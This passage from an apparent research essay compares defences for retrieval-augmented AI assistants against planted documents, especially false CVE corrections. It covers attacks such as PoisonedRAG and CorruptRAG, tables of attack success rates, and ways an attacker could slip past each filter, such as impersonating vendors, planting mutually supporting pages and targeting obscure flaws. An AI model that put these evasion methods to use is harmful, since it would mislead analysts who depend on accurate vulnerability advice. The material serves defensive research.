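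Open WebUI blames the structure of the records. When an issuer withdraws a CVE, the notice replaces the description, but the title, severity score and affected versions often stay in place. A model summarising the whole record then receives one sentence withdrawing the vulnerability and many fields describing it as real. The error would then come from old values left in a corrected record, and wouldn't require the model to remember the flaw from training. A simpler possibility is that the databases generated the summaries before the withdrawal and never replaced them, in which case the model never saw the notice.

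Software can prevent both problems by reading the record's status field before it generates or displays a summary. This works for withdrawn CVEs because the status is a fixed value that a program can check. The Log4j record has no equivalent field for a corrected fix version.

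## Whether defences can tell a false correction from a true one

Without such a field, an assistant has to judge a correction by its text. An attacker could write a false correction for another library in the same form as Apache's true one for Log4j, saying that the earlier advice was wrong, naming a different release as the right one, and giving a reason. A reader couldn't tell from the wording which correction was true.

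The model's memory can't settle the question either, because both pages contradict it. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds of a claim, makes this precise:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(evidence | true correction) / P(evidence | false correction)

If planted corrections read like genuine ones and conflict with the assistant's memory just as often, neither the text nor the conflict changes the odds that a correction is true. To do better, the assistant needs evidence that an attacker can't easily copy, such as proof that the source controls the vendor's website, or the code of the two releases.

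Real planted pages may be clumsier than this, but wording seems to be a weak clue. Zhou and colleagues, who built the TrustRAG defence, measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, and found that the scores of planted and genuine passages overlapped considerably. Jia and colleagues cite research in which people, whatever their background, could not tell machine-written threat reports from real ones.

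Preference tuning on old and new CVE records would probably make a model accept false corrections as well as true ones. This is an inference from the training formula, which rewards the newer text and has no term for who wrote it.

### Instructions, memory and votes

The simplest defence is an instruction in the prompt. The version of InstructRAG that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested tells the model to evaluate retrieved passages critically. Wang and colleagues, who built Astute RAG, describe InstructRAG as asking the model for a rationale that connects its answer to the passages, so results under this name may come from different prompts. Neither version gives the model any new information, so the method can work only if the model already has some reason to doubt the false passage.

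TrustRAG filters retrieved passages in two stages. The first sorts them into two clusters by their embeddings, the lists of numbers used in vector search, and removes a cluster whose members are suspiciously alike. This catches an attacker who plants several variations of one text. The stage is designed to let a single planted page through, because deleting that page's cluster could also delete genuine passages. In the second stage, the model writes out what it learned in training about the question, groups the passages that agree, and filters out those that seem false or irrelevant. It then answers from its training or from the passages, whichever it rates as more reliable.

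The second stage provides nearly all the protection against a single poisoned page. Zhou's team tested GPT-4o on Natural Questions with one PoisonedRAG document per question. The attack succeeded on 39 percent of questions with no defence, 35 percent after the first stage and 4 percent after both. But GPT-4o could answer 76 percent of those questions without any documents. Models recall far fewer individual CVE records, so the second stage would have fewer remembered answers to compare with the retrieved documents.

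Astute RAG makes a similar comparison but lets the model state that it has no reliable knowledge to add. The model could write at most one passage from memory per question and averaged 0.69, so it wrote none for about three questions in ten. The software labels each passage as memory or retrieval. The model then groups passages that agree, proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable answer.

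In one printed example, a model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage it wrote from memory named Zachary Levi, while four retrieved passages named Jason Lee. The model assigned 95 percent confidence to Lee, because multiple sources named him, and 25 percent to Levi. Lee was correct, but a correction published an hour ago would not yet have other sources to support it.

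Both methods rely on memory being right often enough to be worth consulting. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions with Google results and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model's answers with and without retrieval conflicted and only one was right, the answer from memory was right 47.4 percent of the time and the answer from retrieval 52.6 percent. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80 percent of these conflicts. This near-even split doesn't hold when a corrected advisory contradicts a model's outdated memory, because the memory is then always wrong.

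RobustRAG relies on agreement among passages. The model answers from each passage separately, and software combines the answers by a vote, so one planted page can corrupt only one answer. This works if genuine passages outnumber planted ones and agree with one another. But it can reduce accuracy. In Zhou's tests without an attack, switching on RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions from 76 to 45 percent.

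The size of that loss depends on how the vote works. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) tried several thresholds for keeping an answer. With majority voting, accuracy under attack on HotpotQA was 5 percent in their main test but 53 percent in a smaller rerun, a gap they could not explain. A more lenient threshold raised accuracy to 67 percent and let only 3 percent of attacks succeed, though that test had just 30 questions.

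A vote can also reject a true correction. If the retriever returns Apache's revised notice along with four pages that copied the original notice, the vote favours 2.15.0 by four to one.

### Scoring the source

AuthRank, the method of Jia and colleagues, judges a document by its place in the collection. A language model compares pairs of documents on similar subjects. If the later document continues the discussion in the earlier one, the software adds a link from the later to the earlier, with a weight between 0 and 1. Each document then receives a score from the formula that Google once used to rank web pages:

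α(d) = (1 − β)/n + β · Σⱼ (wⱼ / Wⱼ) · α(j)

Here n is the number of documents and β is 0.85. The sum runs over every document j that links to d, wⱼ is the weight of that link, and Wⱼ is the total weight of all links leaving j. The software reduces the scores of old documents and adds credit based on the scores of the author's earlier documents. For each question, the retriever fetches twice as many passages as it needs and keeps those with the highest scores. The model also receives the scores.

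Citation-based scoring can rank a new correction below the notice it corrects. Suppose a collection contains only Apache's first notice, two posts that cite it, and Apache's correction, which nobody has had time to cite. The correction and the two posts each score 0.15/4 = 0.0375. The first notice gets the same base score plus 85 percent of each post's score, for a total of about 0.101, or 2.7 times the correction's score. A planted page in the correction's place would also score 0.0375.

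Credit for the author would separate Apache's correction from the planted page, because Apache has a track record and the attacker doesn't. But Apache's outdated notice would get much the same credit as its correction. The reduction for age is too slow to separate the two, because the correction followed within days and, in the settings Jia's team used, a document loses only 1 percent a month after a grace period.

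Jia and colleagues ran small tests on threat intelligence, asking five questions about hacking groups, such as which country Cozy Bear is affiliated with. They used a collection of about 300 excerpts and ten planted ones per question. For four questions, the best genuine source scored 0.85 to 0.94, the best planted one scored 0.25 to 0.33, and the model answered correctly. For the fifth, the search returned only planted excerpts, all with low scores, and the model declined to answer.

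A sixth test used one fictional blog post, written to build trust in a web domain the attacker planned to use later. Without AuthRank the model called the domain benign, and with it the model replied that it didn't know. That is probably the best answer when the only source is an unknown blog.

None of the six cases concerned a CVE. Jia and colleagues also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the scores. An attacker who did know about them could impersonate a respected author or publish pages that support one another. In two of the four successful cases, the top source was Wikipedia, which Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker can edit.

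### Results against a claimed update

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested InstructRAG, TrustRAG, RobustRAG and Astute RAG on six models. The table shows the success rate on Natural Questions of CorruptRAG, an attack that plants a document presenting the true answer as outdated.

| Model | No defence | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 74% | 70% | 16% | 51% |
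| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 60% | 53% | 18% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 41% | 66% | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 24% | 62% | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 20% | 72% | 20% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 16% | 40% | 6% | 54% |

Astute RAG came close to solving the problem on GPT-5.2, but on GPT-5-mini it left two thirds of the attacks working. A builder who tested it only on GPT-5.2 would miss this difference. Wang and colleagues warn that Astute RAG needs a model with strong reasoning, but that doesn't explain why it worked better on GPT-4o-mini than on GPT-5-mini. Instructions to be sceptical did little for the two smallest models and much more for the others.

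RobustRAG was the most consistent, which makes sense because its vote doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted page is. It was weaker on HotpotQA, where the attack still succeeded on 17 to 40 percent of questions. A fifth defence, which rephrased the user's question before searching, had little effect. On GPT-5.2 it lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 82 to 79 percent.

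TrustRAG did much worse here than in its creators' tests. Even against a bare assertion, it lowered GPT-5.2's rate only from 55 to 50 percent. That is close to what Zhou's team got from their first stage alone, so the two groups may have run different versions. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a filter that looks for contradictions may keep a planted page if the page explains why it contradicts the model's memory.

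The rates come from substring matching, which also counts a refusal as a success for the defence. The defence table has no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how many of the blocked attacks ended in a correct answer. The defence test also left out GPT-5.5, the model on which the claimed update had been the strongest of the five attacks.

We can also learn little about true corrections from the 4 percent for GPT-5.2, because the system had answered every question correctly before the attack, so the claimed update was always false. Suppose the record for one of these questions really had changed. The page announcing the change could have the same text, and the model could have the same memory and the same older passages around it. The system would then give the same answer, apart from random variation, so it would also reject about 96 percent of such true updates. Other pages often support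 a true update, which could make the system more likely to accept it, but those pages may not exist on the first day.

### One warning sign, two readings

Two other defences draw nearly opposite conclusions from the same symptom. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, have the model answer once with all the retrieved passages and then once more with each passage left out. They score passage i as

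Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔHᵢ)

where sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. The software discards the passage with the highest score. A passage that changes the answer and makes the model less certain is therefore a suspect.

*TruthfulRAG*, by Liu, Shang and Zhang, extracts individual facts from the passages and measures how much each raises the model's uncertainty compared with answering from memory alone. It keeps the facts that raise uncertainty beyond a threshold, on the theory that these correct the model's misconceptions. Kumar's team uses a different baseline, comparing a passage with the other passages. Still, if a page contradicts both the other passages and the model's memory, Kumar's method could discard it and TruthfulRAG could keep it.

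Each method was evaluated on a test that suits it. In Kumar's experiments the contradictions were false, and filtering reduced attack success to zero in every defended test, though the attacks succeeded only 3 to 10 percent of the time without a defence. Liu's team scored models on whether they followed passages that contradicted their memory, including some deliberately counterfactual ones. On questions about recent news, their method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 67.3 percent with ordinary retrieval to 85.0 percent. An assistant that favours passages contradicting its memory would presumably keep a planted correction too.

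*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) detects poisoned answers from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt, rather than from the text. In tests on models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, a classifier trained on these activations recognised about 98 percent of poisoned answers and raised false alarms on about 1 percent of correct ones. But the correct examples were ordinary answers based on accurate passages, not true corrections of a wrong memory. The classifier may have learned to recognise a conflict with memory, in which case it would also flag Apache's revision. Testing it on true corrections would show whether it has learned this.

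One of TRIS's three layers has a rule meant to preserve true corrections. A model first answers the question from memory, then judges each passage. It drops a passage only if the passage strongly contradicts the remembered answer and shows no evidence of a legitimate update. The exception is sensible, but attackers write claimed updates to supply such evidence. Bin Munir and colleagues tested the system against PoisonedRAG documents and reworded variants of them, so their results don't show how well the exception works against a document like CorruptRAG's.

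### A vulnerability disclosed last week

Suppose an analyst asks about a week-old flaw. The model learned nothing about it in training, and the retriever returns five passages, only one of which names a fix. The table shows how each defence would probably treat that passage, judging from how the defence works.

| Defence | Treatment of the only page that names a fix |
|---|---|
| InstructRAG | The model may hedge, but has little basis for accepting or rejecting the page |
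| TrustRAG | The first stage keeps it, and the second has no real memory to compare it with |
| Astute RAG | The model reports no reliable memory and probably follows the page |
| RobustRAG | A lenient threshold keeps its answer, and a strict one discards it |
| AuthRank | It scores low unless the author has earlier documents in the collection |
| RAGuard | The filter discards it, because removing it changes the answer most |
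| TRIS | The memory layer abstains, and the other layers judge the page's form and similarity to other passages |

Most of these defences treat a page the same way whether the vendor or an attacker wrote it. AuthRank is the clearest exception, but only for authors it has seen before. Kumar and colleagues concede that their filter can remove a harmless passage because it contains a unique fact. But if an attacker plants two pages that agree, removing either one changes little, so both may survive.

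A model that knows nothing about a vulnerability may still invent details, as ChatGPT did when it wrote believable advisories for made-up CVE identifiers. TrustRAG's second stage asks the model to write out what it knows, so the model could end up weighing an invented version number against the vendor's real one. Astute RAG lets the model write nothing, which is safer if the model uses that option.

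Bin Munir and colleagues came closest to testing this case, using ten questions about events after the model's training cutoff. The memory layer abstained on all ten, the system kept all 50 genuine documents, and the other two layers removed all 30 planted ones. The result is good, but the sample is very small, and those two layers have weaknesses that matter here.

One layer compares the start of each passage with the question, because PoisonedRAG documents often begin by repeating it. An attacker can reword the opening without lowering the passage's search ranking much. A genuine advisory may also open with its CVE identifier. If an analyst types only that identifier, the layer could mistake the real advisory for a planted one, depending on how it splits the identifier into words.

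The other layer clusters the passages and keeps the largest cluster. With only five passages, between 85 and 93 percent of attacks succeeded in the team's tests on Natural Questions. The system was stable with ten passages or more, but a week-old flaw may not have ten relevant pages. Retrieving several sources helped Park and colleagues' security agents, but that also depends on enough relevant pages existing.

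### What the defence papers measure

A researcher has to test a defence on both true and false corrections to know whether it can tell them apart. None of the main results in these papers covers both for the same system and the same kind of claim. Zhurekbay and colleagues report only attack success. Zhou and colleagues also report accuracy without an attack, which TrustRAG often improves, for example from 76 to 84 percent for GPT-4o on Natural Questions. But most of these questions have stable answers, so it helps to rely on what the model learned in training, which would hurt on a question whose answer has since changed.

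Astute RAG's 80 percent comes closer to measuring this, because its conflicts include cases where retrieval was right and memory wrong. But the figure combines those cases with ones where memory was right, so a system could reach it by choosing well in both, or by nearly always following the passages and occasionally keeping a correct memory. The TRIS test on recent events doesn't settle the question either, since it covers questions where the model has no memory rather than an outdated one. Jia and colleagues state that they did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses legitimate new documents.

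ClashEval did measure both directions when its researchers adjusted for the model's confidence, though with altered documents rather than an attacker's.

The missing experiment would start with real pairs of old and corrected CVE records. A researcher could write a false version of each correction, changing only the version number, and give a defended assistant either the true or the false one. The difference between the two acceptance rates would show how well the defence tells them apart. If the assistant had no information beyond the text, the difference would probably be small for flaws the model doesn't know well.

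### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose two models are given the same 1,000 retrieved records, all of which contradict what the models learned in training. Of these records, 970 are true corrections and 30 are planted. One model follows nearly everything it reads, and the other is cautious.

| | Trusting model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| True corrections followed | 98% | 60% |
| Planted records followed | 98% | 10% |
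| Stale-memory errors | 970 × 0.02 ≈ 19 | 970 × 0.40 = 388 |
| Planted-document errors | 30 × 0.98 ≈ 29 | 30 × 0.10 = 3 |

The cautious model would look excellent in a paper that reports only attack success, but it makes about eight times as many errors overall because true corrections are much more common than false ones.

The two errors need not cost the same. Let a planted-document error cost c times as much as a stale-memory error. The cautious model avoids 26.4 planted-document errors and adds 368.6 stale-memory errors, so it is the better choice only if

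c > 368.6 / 26.4 ≈ 14

c may not be that large. An analyst who installs Log4j 2.15.0 because a model relied on outdated training data is exposed to a flaw with a severity score of 9.0, which may be as bad as anything a planted page could cause. A planted error is worse mainly because the attacker knows about the weakness and may be waiting to exploit it.

The threshold also depends on how common planted records are. If they made up 0.3 percent of the contradictions instead of 3 percent, c would have to exceed about 144. At 30 percent, it would have to exceed 1. An assistant that searches only official records could therefore need different settings from one that searches the open web, even if both use the same model.

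ClashEval's rates for GPT-4o give a less extreme comparison. On the same 1,000 records, the adjustment would cut planted-document errors from about 18 to 6 and raise stale-memory errors from about 40 to 165. It would reduce overall harm if a planted-document error did more than about ten times as much harm as a stale-memory error.

These calculations assume the attacker chose the subjects of the 30 planted records at random. A real attacker would pick flaws that matter, which makes each error more harmful. With c at 50, the cautious model does much better, with errors adding up to about 538 units of harm, compared with about 1,489 for the trusting model.

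But the attacker can also pick flaws on which the cautious model is weak. Its 10 percent may be an average of strong resistance on famous vulnerabilities and almost none on obscure ones, where what it remembers is little more than a guess. If the attacker plants all 30 records on obscure flaws and the cautious model follows every one, its cost rises to 1,888. It would then do worse than the trusting model, because it would have rejected 388 true corrections without blocking any of the false ones.

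Knowing who published a correction can lower both error rates. Suppose 900 of the 970 true corrections come from vendors' own sites and none of the planted records do. An assistant could follow 98 percent of the vendors' corrections and apply the cautious model's rates to everything else. It would make 18 + 28 = 46 stale-memory errors and 3 planted-document errors. The total is about the same as the trusting model's, but with a tenth as many planted-document errors. If the attacker targeted obscure flaws instead, planted-document errors would rise to 30 at most, and stale-memory errors would stay at 46. This gain requires that the assistant can verify that a page comes from the vendor. If an attacker can publish under the vendor's name, the assistant will follow the planted records at the 98 percent rate too.
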